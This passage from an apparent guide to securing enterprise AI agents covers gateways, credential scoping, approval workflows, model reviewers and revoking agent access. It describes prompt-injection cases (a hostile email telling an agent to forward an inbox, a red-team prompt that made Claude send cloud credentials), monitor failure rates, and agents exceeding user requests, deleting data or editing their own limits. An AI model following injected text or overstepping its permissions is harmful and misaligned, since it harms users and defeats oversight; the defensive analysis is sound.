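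Network controls catch some of what a gateway misses. An agent that works through a web browser may click on anything, but it can't change a website's records without sending the site a request, which software can inspect. *The Balkanization of Execution-Security Research for AI Coding Agents* (Rashidi, 2026) describes ceLLMate, a system that works this way. Simpler network controls check only where data is going, and the EchoLeak and ForcedLeak attacks both got data out through approved destinations.

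A sandbox matters most for coding agents, which can run any command on their machine. *Taming AI Agents with seL4* (2026) describes a strict version, in which the core of the operating system gives the agent access only to the functions its task needs. Most sandboxes are looser and have flaws of their own. Rashidi reports that at the Pwn2Own hacking contest in Berlin in 2026, contestants demonstrated security flaws in all three coding agents on the target list: Claude Code, OpenAI's Codex and Cursor. Lists of forbidden commands are especially weak. Researchers tested 1,709 such lists from public code and found that 69% to 98.6% could be bypassed, depending on the type of bypass. A list of permitted commands is safer because it also blocks commands that nobody thought of.

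A company should normally use the gateway and the business system together. Zhou and Zhang give the example of a user who lets an agent send one summary to one person, Alice. The policy records this limit correctly, but the system then issues a credential that permits sending any email to anyone. Either the mail service or something in front of it must check that the recipient is Alice. Business systems also sometimes skip checks because their developers assumed that the software in front had already made them. Microsoft advises that every system check permissions again on each call.

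### Who holds the key

The gateway can enforce its policy only if the agent has no way to call the mail system directly. Usually, the gateway holds the mail token and gives the agent a pass that works only at the gateway. *MiniScope* (Zhu, Tseng and colleagues, 2025) describes how this works. The agent submits its plan, the software works out which permissions the plan needs, and the user approves any new ones. The agent then receives a pass for the session. When the agent makes a tool call, the software checks it against the approved permissions, swaps the pass for the real credential and forwards the call.

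If the agent were given the real credential, it could submit a harmless plan to get it and then use it for something else. If the agent has only a pass, an attacker whose text gets it to reveal everything it knows still gets nothing that the mail system will accept. Noyan's *Dynamic Capability Scoping for Enterprise AI Agents* makes the general point that an agent can't misuse a credential it doesn't have, however clever it is. This protection covers only the credentials the company has moved to the gateway, so a stray token like the one at PocketOS would still work.

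Ma and Schmid treat sensitive data the same way. When their agent reads an invoice, the gateway keeps the original and returns a reference such as INV_42 with a short summary of the vendor, the amount and the due date. The agent can ask to send INV_42 to an approver, and a separate component fetches the original after the checks. On AgentLeak, a test of whether agents expose private data, the share of cases with a leak fell from 94% to 3%. The remaining weakness is the summary, which has to reveal some of the data for the agent to be useful.

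The gateway is an attractive target because it holds the keys to every connected system. Anyone who takes it over can use those systems, and Ma and Schmid state that their design does not survive such an attack. A company can limit the damage by giving the gateway a separate, narrow credential for each system and each agent, instead of one administrator key for everything.

The risk grows when an outside vendor runs the connector. The vendor then stores tokens for the company's mail or CRM on its own servers, usually alongside those of many other customers, and a thief who breaks in once can use them all. In the Salesloft Drift breach, thieves used tokens stolen from a vendor to get into companies' Salesforce records. The company's own gateway can't stop this, because the thief uses the token directly on the business system. The company can then rely only on the business system's own limits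 and on canceling the token there.

Vendors may also request more access than their product uses. Zhu and colleagues compared the permissions requested by some ChatGPT and Claude connectors with what their advertised functions needed, and found six that requested more than necessary. ChatGPT's Gmail connector was advertised only for reading email, but its permissions also covered changing and deleting it. Claude's Google Drive connector included an optional permission to modify and delete files. Either company may have changed this since December 2025, but a buyer can repeat the comparison by checking the consent screen against the product's list of functions. If a connector requests permission to delete data but has no function that does so, the buyer should ask for a narrower version or refuse the connection.

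### Rules about actions and tracking of data

Researchers have developed two main ways to decide which calls to allow. One sets rules for the actions an agent may take. The other tracks where each piece of data came from and restricts how the agent can use it.

*Progent* (Shi, He and colleagues, 2025) uses rules about which tools an agent may call and the details of each call. Suppose a user asks an agent to carry out a to-do list that Alice has sent by email. At first the rules allow only a search for that email. The list includes posting a summary of recent mail to Slack, so the agent needs permission to read 20 emails and post to one Slack account. One of those emails contains a hostile instruction to forward the inbox to a stranger. No rule allows forwarding, so Progent blocks it, and the agent finishes the user's task.

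A language model writes Progent's rules from the user's request and proposes changes as the agent works. This alone would be unsafe, because this model might also follow instructions in the hostile email. A conventional program therefore proves whether each change would allow anything new. Changes that only narrow the rules take effect at once, and the rest must be approved by a person or allowed by a setting chosen in advance. In the paper's tests, 6% of changes needed approval.

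MiniScope also uses permission rules, but coarser ones. It takes the scopes that services such as Gmail already offer and calculates the smallest set that covers the agent's plan. "Smallest" means permitting the fewest operations, so a scope that permits one delete operation may count as smaller than one that permits five read operations. *Incomparable Minima in Agent Tool Authorization* (2026) adds that Zhu and colleagues do not discuss whether there is always a single best set. Once the user has approved a scope for sending mail, MiniScope doesn't check the recipients.

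*Can CaMeLs Talk?* (Peters-Gill, Semler and colleagues, 2026) explains that CaMeL divides the agent between two language models. The planning model sees the user's request but none of the outside text, and it writes a short program listing the steps. The second model reads the outside text but can't use any tools. For the parcel agent, the program might find the order number in the customer's email, look up the delivery date and reply with it. Hostile text in the email could make the second model return a wrong order number, but it can't add a step that forwards the inbox. CaMeL also records where each value came from, so a policy can block any message that would send data from one customer's record to another customer. Progent's rules can't do that because they check each call without a record of where its contents came from.

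Most tests of these systems use AgentDojo, a set of simulated tasks in banking, travel, Slack and office work in which some of the data contains an attacker's instructions. The figures from 2025 are now mostly out of date, because researchers have since tested the same systems with new attacks and harder tasks.

| Test | System | Attacks that succeeded | Tasks completed |
|---|---|---|---|
| AgentDojo, 2025, Shi and colleagues | Progent | 1.0%, down from 39.9% | About as many as without it |
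| Agent Security Bench, 2025, Shi and colleagues | Progent | 3.9%, down from 70.3% | About as many as without it |
| Ten real applications, 2025, Zhu and colleagues | MiniScope | Not measured | Not measured; 1–6% slower |
| AgentDojo, 2026, Ma and Schmid | Progent | 3.8% | 60.8% |
| AgentDojo, 2026, Ma and Schmid | CaMeL | 0% | 29.9% |
| AgentDojo with adaptive attacks, 2026, Ma and colleagues | CaMeL | At most 1.8% | 26–53% |
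| AgentDyn, 2026, Ma and colleagues | Progent | 4–15% | 2–7% |

The rows come from tests with different models and settings, so the large differences between them are more informative than the small ones. CaMeL stops nearly all attacks, but agents using it fail at many ordinary tasks. Progent does well on AgentDojo, where the tasks are fairly predictable, and badly on AgentDyn, where they are more open-ended. Agents with no protection completed 37% to 47% of the AgentDyn tasks, so Progent prevented most of the useful work and still let some attacks through.

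Hand-written rules seem to work better where the job is predictable. *Bounded Agents* (2026) compares its own system with Progent on AgentDojo, using rules people wrote in advance. No attack succeeded against either system, and agents using Progent still completed about 60% of banking tasks and 89% of office tasks while under attack. Hand-written rules suit most of the connections in this guide, because a support or invoice agent does the same few jobs every day and someone can write its rules once.

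CaMeL may prevent fewer tasks from being completed as models improve. Ma and colleagues tested mostly small models, including GPT-4o-mini, which is far behind today's best. Peters-Gill and colleagues found that fewer tasks were lost with more capable models, which are better at writing the program in advance. They also found that CaMeL can fail when several agents work together. In their example, one agent fetched job applicants' details from a database that contained a hostile instruction, and a coordinating agent passed a summary to a third agent to send. The third agent treated the summary as part of its instructions and emailed the details to the attacker, although CaMeL was applied to all three agents. Their remedy was to pass instructions and data between agents through separate channels. Across a larger set of tasks, attacks succeeded 12.9% of the time without CaMeL, 0.2% with CaMeL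 on each agent and 0.0% with the separate channels.

Surapani and colleagues note that researchers have not agreed on how to evaluate such systems. They recommend measuring wrongful refusals, delay and the burden on users, as well as attacks blocked. A company comparing products should ask how many of its own routine tasks an agent completes with the rules switched on.

### A second route, an old permission and a harmful message

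The most common way round a gateway is a second route to the same system. The parcel agent's gateway may check every email, but the helpdesk software has its own "notify customer" button that the agent can also press. Progent has a similar gap when installed the easiest way, as a separate program between the agent and its tools. Shi and colleagues acknowledge that it then can't control tools built into the agent. One simple check is to turn off the gateway's access and ask the agent to send a customer a message. If the customer receives it, there is another route.

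A permission can also be valid when the gateway checks it but out of date when the agent acts. The agent might get permission at 2 pm to reply to a customer, wait for the carrier's system, and send the message at 4 pm, after the customer has closed the account. The gateway has to check permission at the moment of sending. Rashidi describes a related flaw in Claude Code, since fixed, in which the tool could run code from an untrusted project before the user had said whether to trust it.

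Permissions also tend to outlast the work they were granted for. *CreepScope* (2026) distinguishes checking each call from removing a permission after use, and a system can check every call correctly without ever removing a permission. If the parcel agent was given access to payment records for one complaint in March, every later call to those records will pass until someone withdraws the access. Rashidi describes a design called PORTICO that withdraws each permission as soon as the part of the task that needed it ends.

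Checking calls one at a time also misses limits that several agents share. Zhou and Zhang describe a user who wants one item and an agent that asks two others to buy it, each with permission to buy one. Both stay within their limits, but the user gets two items. The same can happen when a purchase goes through but the agent times out before receiving confirmation and tries again. The gateway needs a shared count of remaining purchases, which it reduces before each purchase. It also needs a reference number that stays the same when the agent retries, so that the shop can recognise the repeat.

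Some harmful actions satisfy every rule. The parcel agent might write to the right customer about the right order and promise $5,000 in compensation. Shi and colleagues state that Progent can't stop attacks that stay within the permissions the task needs, such as text that persuades an agent to prefer one seller's product, or attacks that affect only what the agent writes. The shop can reduce this risk by having the agent fill in a template with a date and an order number instead of writing freely, and by sending messages that don't fit the template to a person for review.

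The rules may also be wrong. Rashidi reviewed 39 papers on the security of coding agents and found that every enforcement method in them assumes the policy is written correctly. If someone types a limit of $10,000 instead of $100, the gateway will enforce the $10,000 limit. A second person should review each policy change, as they would a change to the shop's payment software.

### Can the agent change its own limits?

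A check is outside the model only if the agent cannot alter it, wherever it runs. ScopeGate, for example, can run inside the agent's own application, next to it on the same machine or on a central gateway. Mellafe Zuvic regards all three as equally secure if every call passes through the check and the policy stays out of the model's reach. That is reasonable for the parcel agent, which can only search, look up and reply. A coding agent that can run commands might edit or stop a program on its own machine, so its check should run on a different machine.

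The policy should be examined first. Many companies keep its rules in a file in their code repository, and a coding agent with permission to merge changes there could raise its own limits. It might do so without an attacker, while trying to fix a "permission denied" error. The agent's account should have no right to change the file, approve a change to it or restart the gateway with different settings.

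The agent also must not be able to obtain new credentials, either directly or through another agent. An agent that can create keys in a cloud account, reset a password or read a mailbox that receives reset links can give itself access that the gateway has no record of. If the parcel agent can get a new token by asking an IT support agent, it controls its own credentials in practice.

The gateway and the business systems should write the logs, and the agent's account should have no right to edit or delete them. The patching agent's account in the six agencies' scenario had that right. An agent's own report of its work can't replace the gateway's log, but it is useful to compare the two, since a difference is a reason to investigate.

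Someone can check all of this in an afternoon by signing in with the agent's permissions and trying to change the policy, create a key and delete a log entry. Each attempt should fail and be recorded in a log that the agent's account cannot alter.

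## Human approval for selected actions

A gateway can block a $5,000 refund, but it can't determine whether a customer deserves a $90 refund that its rules allow. A company can tolerate occasional errors in most actions, but in a few an error would do so much harm that a person should decide each time whether the agent may proceed. This works only if there are few enough of these actions for people to review them carefully, and if the agent then does exactly what the reviewer saw.

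### Choosing the actions

The Australian Signals Directorate and its partner agencies advise organisations to classify an agent's actions by impact, likelihood and reversibility. Likelihood is the hardest to judge, because nobody can say how likely a given invoice is to be false. Novelty is a practical substitute, because software can detect that the company has never paid this account, that an amount is far above the usual, or that the agent has never used this tool before.

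Reversibility alone is a poor guide to which actions need approval. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) analysed about a million tool calls by its customers' software and judged only 0.8% of them irreversible. But nearly half of the calls analysed were for software engineering, where people can undo most changes. The parcel agent ends almost every case with an email, which can't be undone, so a rule requiring approval for every irreversible action would send nearly all its replies to a person.

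*A Two-Dimensional Framework for AI Agent Design Patterns* (2026) describes a way to combine the criteria. Software first refuses anything on a forbidden list, then allows anything on a low-risk list, and sends the rest to a person. An action that nobody has classified therefore waits for a person's decision. The result might look like this for the shop's agents.

| Action | Impact if wrong | Can staff undo it? | New? | Treatment |
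|---|---|---|---|---|
| Send a delivery date on the standard template | Low | No | No | Allow |
| Promise compensation in free text | Medium | No | Often | Ask one person |
| Pay a known supplier at its usual account | Medium to high | Often not | No | Ask one person |
| Pay a supplier at a new account | High | Often not | Yes | Ask two people, after a phone check |
| Delete customer records in bulk | Very high | Only from a backup | Yes | Refuse |

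The agencies say that designers or operators, not the agent, must decide which actions need approval. Hostile text that gets an agent to pay a false invoice can also get it to treat the payment as routine, in which case an agent that decides when to ask would not ask. Mistakes can have the same effect. If the PocketOS agent wrongly classed its deletion as confined to the test environment, it would have had no reason to request approval.

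An agent can ask for more reviews than the rules require, as long as it can't waive a required one. On complex tasks, Anthropic's coding agent, Claude Code, stops to ask for clarification more often than users interrupt it, although Anthropic warns that it may not stop at the right moments.

### What a sound approval involves

1. The gateway freezes the action. It stores the complete request, including the recipient, the amount, any files and the exact change, where the agent can't edit it.
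2. Software fills the approval screen from the stored request and the company's own records. The agent's explanation may appear too, with a label that says where it came from.
3. A person approves or refuses, using a login that the agent can't reach.
4. The approval applies to that stored request only. It works once and expires after a set time.
5. Just before acting, the gateway compares the action with the stored request, as in Ma and Schmid's design, and runs its ordinary checks again. Any difference voids the approval.

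If an approval could be used more than once, a retry could pay the same invoice twice. If approvals didn't expire, a payment approved on Monday might go out on Friday, after the company had got into a dispute with the supplier.

An approver needs to see what will change, in terms they understand. The agent's summary can't replace the real details, because an agent that has accepted a false invoice as real will summarise it convincingly. Many products show too little, and *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* (2026) found some that ask for permission with no context at all. Even the exact command may not be enough. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) gives the example of a prompt that shows the precise command to run a script called setup.py, when the script could do almost anything.

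Salerno, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *Let the Agent Do It?*, interviewed 18 software practitioners and surveyed another 115 about approval prompts. They recommend showing more clearly whether an action is reversible and letting people reject a whole approach as well as a single action. If a manager refuses a $6,000 payment, for instance, the agent shouldn't request two payments of $3,000 instead. They also advise against treating repeated approvals as a lasting preference, since someone who has clicked "yes" ten times may be tired.

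### A supplier payment with changed bank details

Suppose the shop's invoice agent reads an email from Northgate, its packaging supplier. The email says that Northgate has changed banks, and the attached invoice for $48,200 shows a new account. The change may be real, but a thief who had broken into Northgate's mailbox could send the same message from the right address with the right order number.

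The agent prepares two requests, one to change the account in the supplier record and one to pay the invoice. It has no permission to complete either. The gateway freezes both, and the finance team sees this screen.

| Detail | Value | Source |
|---|---|---|
| Supplier | Northgate Packaging | Supplier record |
| Invoice | 2291, for goods received on 20 November | Purchasing system |
| Amount | $48,200, within the usual range | Finance system |
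| Account on record | Ends in 4417; 31 earlier payments | Finance system |
| Requested account | Ends in 9082; no earlier payments | Email of 3 December |
| Phone check | Not done | Finance team |
| Agent's explanation | Supplier has moved to another bank | Agent, unverified |

A finance clerk phones Northgate on a number that the shop had on file before the email arrived, and asks the contact to read out the new account number. Replying to the email or ringing the number on the invoice would reach whoever sent them. The clerk also has to make the call rather than accept one, because a thief could ring the shop. If the account numbers match, the clerk records the conversation and approves the change to the supplier record.

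A second employee then approves or rejects the payment, after confirming that the goods arrived, the amount matches the order and the clerk made the call. The finance system won't accept this approval from the clerk or from whoever ordered the packaging.

This approval covers a payment of $48,200 for invoice 2291 to the full account number shown on the screen, and it expires at 5 pm. If the agent adds a $1,200 delivery charge, the approval is void and the second employee has to review the payment again. If the account in the supplier record changes again, the phone check must also be repeated. If the connection to the bank fails during the payment, nobody approves another attempt until the finance team has found out whether the money was sent.

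For high-stakes actions, the agencies recommend agreement among several agents in addition to human approval. A second agent could help by comparing the invoice with the order, but it shouldn't count as the second approver, because a convincing false invoice may fool both agents.

### How much reviewing a company can afford

The daily workload is the number of actions, times the share that people review, times the time each review takes. For an agent that carries out 2,000 actions a day, at 30 seconds per review:

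- all actions: 2,000 × 30 seconds = 60,000 seconds, or 16.7 hours;
- 2% of actions: 40 × 30 seconds = 1,200 seconds, or 20 minutes.

The first figure is more time than two people have in a full working day, even without breaks. One person can fit the second between other tasks. But some actions take much longer than the average. If four of the 40 actions are changes of bank details that take 15 minutes each, the total rises from 20 minutes to 78.

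The best way to reduce reviews is to set strict limits on what the agent can do without one. When Anthropic put Claude Code in a sandbox, the agent could change files in its own workspace and connect to approved servers freely, and needed permission only for actions beyond those limits. Permission prompts fell by 84% in the company's internal use, according to Anthropic's *Beyond permission prompts*. The same reduction would cut the 2,000 reviews to 320, which would still take 2 hours 40 minutes. For email, the equivalent of a sandbox is a policy that restricts the agent to a fixed recipient and a template.

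### Whether people review well

Claude Code's users accepted about 93% of its permission prompts, according to Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode*. By August 2026 the figure was 97%, according to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026). Users weren't necessarily careless, because most of the commands were probably safe. However, they rejected 39% of the plans Claude proposed. A plan gives people more to disagree with than a single command, but they may also pay more attention to an occasional question about the whole job.

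An experiment that Anthropic reported with the August figures gives stronger evidence. A research firm hired 1,053 professional testers for a coding study and replaced one permission prompt in each session with a clearly dangerous command. Of these testers, 143 (13.6%) refused it. The refusal rate was about 17% when the command appeared early in a session and about 5% when it appeared after 50 or more prompts. The testers weren't protecting their own systems, and Anthropic was arguing for a product that replaces such prompts. Still, two academic-style studies with no commercial interest in the result also found that people approve many actions they should refuse.

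In *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, Yan (2026) had 113 people from outside the software industry supervise an agent through a simulated day of email, travel and shopping. Seven of the agent's 18 actions went beyond what the user had asked for, such as reading private messages or buying a $25 lounge pass. In *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow*, Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues (2026) asked 80 volunteers to make 12 decisions each, half of them on requests that broke the user's stated restrictions.

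| Test | Bad requests | Share that reviewers refused |
|---|---|---|
| Hossain and colleagues, short description only | 6 of 12 | 45% |
| Hossain and colleagues, combined effect stated | 6 of 12 | 76% |
| Yan, approval of every action | 7 of 18 | 60% |
| Anthropic, coding prompts | 1 in a session | 14% |

The tasks differ too much for a strict comparison, and some of Yan's bad requests were mild, such as phoning the airport to confirm a flight. But reviewers did worst where bad requests were rarest. Nearly every request in a real finance department is genuine, so the lower figures are probably the better guide to how well people review a long queue of similar prompts.

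A second approver adds limited protection. If two people each caught 13.6% of dangerous requests and their errors were independent, about 75% (0.864 × 0.864) would still get past both. Two people reading the same misleading screen, however, are likely to make the same mistake. In the Northgate example, most of the protection comes from the phone call, which provides information the thief doesn't control.

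Approval screens with better information can reduce unsafe approvals. Hossain and colleagues showed each group of 20 volunteers a different screen. Unsafe approvals fell from 55% with a short description to 43% with the exact details of the action, and to 33% when the screen also included the user's original restriction and a full log. The last group saw the same facts presented as a statement of the combined effect, such as that the attachment came from raw invoice rows, and its rate was 24%. The difference between the last two groups could be due to chance. The median decision took 16 seconds with the short description and 33 seconds with the statement, so a company that wants careful reviews should allow at least half a minute for each.

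Reviewers also need a visible sign that something is wrong. In *Looks Fine to Me*, Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026) had 36 people complete programming tasks with a coding agent that sometimes made mistakes. Participants readily noticed a mistake that caused a test to fail. When the code passed the available checks but was wrong, they often missed the problem and remained confident. The Northgate screen therefore states that the shop has never paid the new account, instead of leaving the clerk to compare two numbers.

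These problems also occur with other kinds of automation. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) cites a 1999 study in which flight crews cross-checked less when they had an automated aid. Expertise doesn't reliably protect people. *Are You Sure?* (2026) tested whether 303 people would notice that an agent had been turned against them, and found that IT professionals were vulnerable too.

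People supervise agents differently as they gain experience. Newer users of Claude Code let it run without approvals in about 20% of sessions, and users with 750 sessions do so in over 40%. Over a similar range of experience, the share of turns in which users interrupted it rose from 5% to about 9%. Anthropic interprets this as a shift from approving each step to watching and stepping in when needed. Stepping in can work for code, but a payment may be final before anyone interrupts. Many people who stop approving actions also don't watch closely. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* analysed 290 reports of mishandled files, and in 80 of them users had turned on automatic approval.

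### Drafts, delays and samples

The agent can draft a message for a person to send. If nobody reviews the draft, it stays unsent, and the reviewer can correct the text instead of just rejecting it. Drafts suit a new agent or a small volume of difficult messages. But reading 2,000 drafts takes as long as reviewing 2,000 actions, and people grow used to good drafts just as they do to safe approval prompts.

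A delay lets the agent act alone but holds the result, as Railway now does for 48 hours with deletions. It takes no staff time on ordinary days and lets staff cancel a batch when a customer complains or an alarm goes off. It only works if someone is watching, so a ten-minute hold on emails is of little use at 3 am, and a hold long enough to cover the night would annoy customers who want a quick answer.

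Checking a sample of actions afterwards takes little effort and shows how often the agent makes mistakes, but it is a poor way to catch a particular one. A random 2% sample has a 2% chance of including any single bad action. If the agent makes the same mistake *n* times, the chance of the sample including it at least once is 1 − 0.98ⁿ, which is 18% for ten mistakes and 87% for a hundred. Sampling therefore suits small errors that repeat, such as a wrong returns policy. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (2026) argues that reviewing outputs alone misses many errors, so whoever checks the sample should also look at what the agent read and did.

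### A second model as reviewer

*How Agents Ask for Permission* (2026), a survey of 21 permission systems, found that commercial agents have offered little between constant approval prompts and review by another model. Anthropic made model review, which it calls auto mode, the default for new Claude Code sessions on several plans in August 2026. In October it said most of its other apps would follow on those plans. Administrators can set a different default for Claude Code, so a company should check which one its staff are using.

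According to Anthropic, the reviewer receives the user's messages and the agent's tool calls, but not the agent's explanations, which might lead it to a bad decision, or the documents the agent has read, which might contain hostile instructions. A quick first pass flags doubtful actions, and a slower second pass reviews only those. If the reviewer blocks three actions in a row, or 20 in a session, a person takes over.

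In the first published tests, the reviewer wrongly blocked 0.4% of 10,000 ordinary actions, which would mean about eight false alarms a day for an agent taking 2,000 actions. It missed 17% of 52 real cases in which an agent had gone further than its user wanted. With so few cases, the true miss rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 9% to 30%. When it missed a case, it had usually identified the danger but misjudged whether the user had agreed to it. In the later experiment with testers, it blocked 89% of the dangerous commands, and its performance didn't decline as sessions grew longer.

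Anthropic also looked at real sessions that its safety systems had flagged. Serious harm that the user hadn't explicitly asked for appeared in 6.3% of the flagged sessions with manual approval and 2.4% of those in auto mode. This comparison is weaker because users chose their own mode and may have used manual approval for riskier work.

A second model is clearly better than a tired person at screening large numbers of routine commands. It is a poor substitute for a person carefully checking a single payment, and Anthropic still advises people to review high-stakes changes to live systems themselves. It also cannot replace fixed limits, because attackers who adapt can get past model-based filters. It is best used to flag potentially harmful actions among those the fixed limits already allow.

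Passing doubtful cases to a person doesn't guarantee a good decision. In one of Yan's groups, a model reviewed each action first and referred all seven out-of-task actions to the participants, who approved 46% of them. People who had written their own standing rules did worse. They chose "ask me" for 114 of 140 rules, then approved 67% of the out-of-task actions referred to them. The group wasn't fully random, because Yan recruited extra people for it later. Even so, a company should automatically block actions it already knows it would refuse, and ask a person only about cases that need judgement.

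### What approval cannot catch

Some approvers can't judge the requests they receive. Anthropic's *How we contain Claude across products* says that office workers shouldn't have to decide whether a line of code is safe, and that administrators should set a fixed boundary instead. The same applies to a support worker asked to approve a change to database permissions.

Sometimes the person who would approve an action has unknowingly started the attack. In an internal exercise in February 2026, an Anthropic researcher emailed a colleague a ready-made prompt that looked like routine work but included an instruction to send the colleague's cloud credentials to an outside address. The colleague ran it, and Claude sent the credentials in 24 of 25 repeat runs. A reviewer that checks actions against the user's request would have found nothing odd, because the instruction came from the user. Anthropic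 concludes that only limits on which files the agent can read and where it can send data would reliably have stopped the attack.

Approval is weakest against harm that builds up over many steps. Suppose the parcel agent opens 400 customer records a day, one for each case. Hostile text gets it to copy one address from each record into an internal note, and on Friday it asks to send the note to the delivery company. Each read was part of a genuine case, the delivery company is an approved recipient, and the approver sees a file with an ordinary name. Requiring approval for every read would add 400 prompts a day, none of which would look suspicious.

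Hossain and colleagues built a monitor for this problem. It records which data went into each file and checks the combined effect of the earlier steps and the next one against the user's original restriction. In a scripted test, it caught 69 of 80 violations that depended on earlier steps, but only 16 when it kept no record of those steps. When it could block actions, successful attacks against one small model fell from 52 to 6 out of 120, while the number of ordinary tasks completed fell from 104 to 100. The monitor needs a full record of what the agent does, which many connected tools don't provide. With part of the record missing, it caught 51 of the 80 violations.

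Telling reviewers about the combined effect isn't always enough. When a violation depended on a chain of steps, volunteers who saw the statement approved 7 of 30 bad requests, the same number as those who saw only the log. A simpler safeguard for the parcel agent is to limit how many customers' details any one file or message may contain. With a limit of one, the gateway would block Friday's message even if nobody noticed the pattern.

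## Stopping an agent and limiting the damage

Some bad actions will get past both the gateway's rules and a tired approver. Staff then have to stop the agent, cut off its access and repair what they can, and the damage depends largely on how long that takes. The model may not follow an instruction to stop, and closing the agent's program isn't enough because much of what keeps the agent working runs elsewhere.

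### What has to stop

Even if a support worker closes the program as soon as the parcel agent starts sending customers each other's addresses, everything else in this table could continue.

| What to stop | What happens if staff miss it |
|---|---|
| The running process | The agent continues its current task |
| Live sessions | A browser or app that has already logged in stays logged in |
| Access tokens | Anyone with a copy can keep making calls until the token expires |
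| Refresh tokens, which a program trades for new access tokens | The agent gets a new access token each time the old one expires |
| Queued and scheduled jobs | Messages written earlier still go out, and the overnight run starts as usual |
| Sub-agents | They finish the work with their own credentials |
| Vendors' copies of credentials | The vendor's connector, or a thief who has broken into it, can still get in |

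In Salesforce, revoking a refresh token also ends the access tokens that came from it, but revoking an access token ends only that one (Salesforce's *Revoking OAuth Tokens*). If an administrator revokes only the access token, the agent may use the refresh token to get a new one and resume minutes later.

Vendors' copies of access tokens are the easiest to overlook. Clicking "disconnect" on a vendor's website may delete the vendor's copy without cancelling the token, so a stolen copy would still work. Composio, which runs connectors for agents, did not add a way to cancel tokens at the mail or CRM service itself until May 2026, according to its *New Endpoint* (2026). In Microsoft's system, a vendor's application may sign in with credentials that the vendor manages, which Compass Security (2026) describes as outside the customer's direct control. The customer can still disable the application's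 account in its own system.

### Who acts, and in what order

1. The person on duty blocks the agent at the gateway, which then refuses its next call to any connected system.
2. The same person pauses the agent's schedule and queue, and then stops the process. In the opposite order, the scheduler might restart it.
3. An administrator disables the agent's account, revokes its refresh and access tokens and ends its sessions in every connected system.
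4. The administrator does the same for any sub-agent that the logs show it called.
5. The administrator revokes vendors' tokens in the mail system and the CRM, and asks the vendors to delete their copies.
6. The security team replaces every password and key the agent could have read.
7. Someone tries the old tokens on each system and checks the logs for later calls.

Nobody should delete the agent's account, prompts or logs during these steps, because investigators will need them.

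NHIMG, a publication about software identities, also recommends starting with the narrowest reliable switch and working outwards, but it begins by revoking the agent's token. Starting at the gateway is usually better, because a revoked token may keep working for a while. If the token has been stolen, however, the administrator should start with steps 3 and 5, because the thief can use it without going through the gateway.

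The person on duty needs permission to take the first two steps without asking anyone. Acting on a false alarm makes some customers wait an hour for a reply, but spending that hour looking for the head of support may let the agent keep sending out addresses. Restarting the agent should require both its owner and someone else who can explain what went wrong.

In Microsoft's login service, Entra ID, an "Agent ID Administrator" can disable a single agent or a blueprint, the template from which a company creates many similar agents (Microsoft's *Disable agent identities in your tenant*). But Datadog Security Labs' *Entra Agent ID* (2026) warns that someone with the same role can add credentials to a blueprint and so take over every agent made from it. A company shouldn't give that role to everyone on the weekend rota, but it can give them a small tool that only disables agents.

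Microsoft also lets an administrator block all agent identities at once, and advises first testing the block in a mode that only reports its effects. That test has to happen before an incident, because nobody will have time for it during one. Agents built with older Microsoft tools may not have agent identities, so the block could miss them.

### Why a revoked token may still work

Some systems check with the login service each time they receive a token. Others rely on the token alone. They accept a call if the signature proves that the login service issued the token, the permissions cover the call, and the token hasn't expired. Revoking a token changes a record at the login service, so a system that doesn't check that record will still accept the token until it expires.

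Microsoft's access tokens normally work this way. Insinuator's *Token Theft in Microsoft Entra ID (Part 2 of 4)* (2026) explains that after an administrator disables an account and revokes its refresh tokens, an attacker may still be able to use an existing access token for up to 90 minutes. Finance systems can have the same gap. Saxo Bank says it can't revoke access tokens for its programming interface outright. A customer can disconnect the application, which stops it from getting new tokens, but the current one typically lasts 20 minutes.

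A shorter token lifetime narrows the gap, but programs then have to fetch new tokens more often, and each fetch can fail. Microsoft tried shorter lifetimes and found that they made its services less reliable without eliminating the risk.

With live checks, the business system queries the login service to see whether the token is still valid. Revoking a token takes effect immediately only if the system checks on every request, and many systems reuse a saved result to reduce traffic. PubNub, a messaging service for apps, saves results for 60 seconds, so a revoked token may keep working for up to a minute.

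With shared security signals, the login service notifies the mail system when an administrator disables an account, and the mail system then refuses tokens that have not yet expired. Microsoft calls its version continuous access evaluation. Insinuator tested it on four services, with three measurements for each kind of event. SharePoint and Teams usually cut off access within 10 to 40 seconds, while Exchange, the mail service, often took up to five minutes.

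Coverage is a bigger problem than speed. Insinuator could check 740 Microsoft services and found support for these signals in 33. It found no sign of support in Azure Key Vault, where companies store passwords and keys. A program must also ask for a token that responds to the signals, so a thief with a stolen refresh token may ask for an ordinary one instead. Because Microsoft relies on the signals, it lets some of these tokens last up to 28 hours, so a stolen token could work for longer than before if the right signal never arrives. Administrators can bring the lifetime back to 60–90 minutes by setting how often users must sign in.

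Agents get less of this protection than people do. For software with its own identity, Microsoft's *Continuous access evaluation for workload identities* limits the protection to requests sent through Microsoft Graph, the interface that programs use to reach mail and files. Microsoft began extending the signals to Dataverse, the database behind its CRM products, in August 2026, but its *Power Platform* (2026) announcement covers people who sign in interactively. A company shouldn't assume that an unattended CRM agent is included.

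The delay also depends on how an administrator removes access. According to Google Cloud's *Access change propagation*, a change to an access policy typically takes effect in two minutes, but removing someone from a group can take hours. Temporary credentials from AWS, Amazon's cloud service, last an hour by default, and customers can set them to last up to 12, according to the AWS security blog.

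| System | What the administrator does | Time until access ends |
|---|---|---|
| PubNub | Revokes a token | Up to 1 minute |
| Microsoft 365, with signals | Disables an account | Usually seconds to 5 minutes; Microsoft allows for 15 |
| Google Cloud | Changes an access policy | Typically 2 minutes; possibly 7 or longer |
| Google Cloud | Removes an account from a group | Typically several minutes; possibly hours |
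| Saxo Bank | Disconnects an application | Typically up to 20 minutes |
| Microsoft 365, without signals | Disables an account | Up to 90 minutes |
| AWS | Lets a credential expire | 1 hour by default; up to 12 |
| Microsoft 365 | Changes a group or access policy | Up to a day |

In an emergency, an administrator should disable the agent's account, not just remove it from a group. AWS customers don't have to wait for temporary credentials to expire. AWS's *Revoke IAM role temporary security credentials* describes a rule that rejects every temporary credential issued before a chosen time. Legitimate programs then have to get new ones. AWS's *Use a Deny policy to revoke active user permissions* explains how to set up in advance a separate emergency rule that blocks a named user.

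### Estimating the exposure

The delay matters because an agent keeps working through it. A simple estimate of the damage is:

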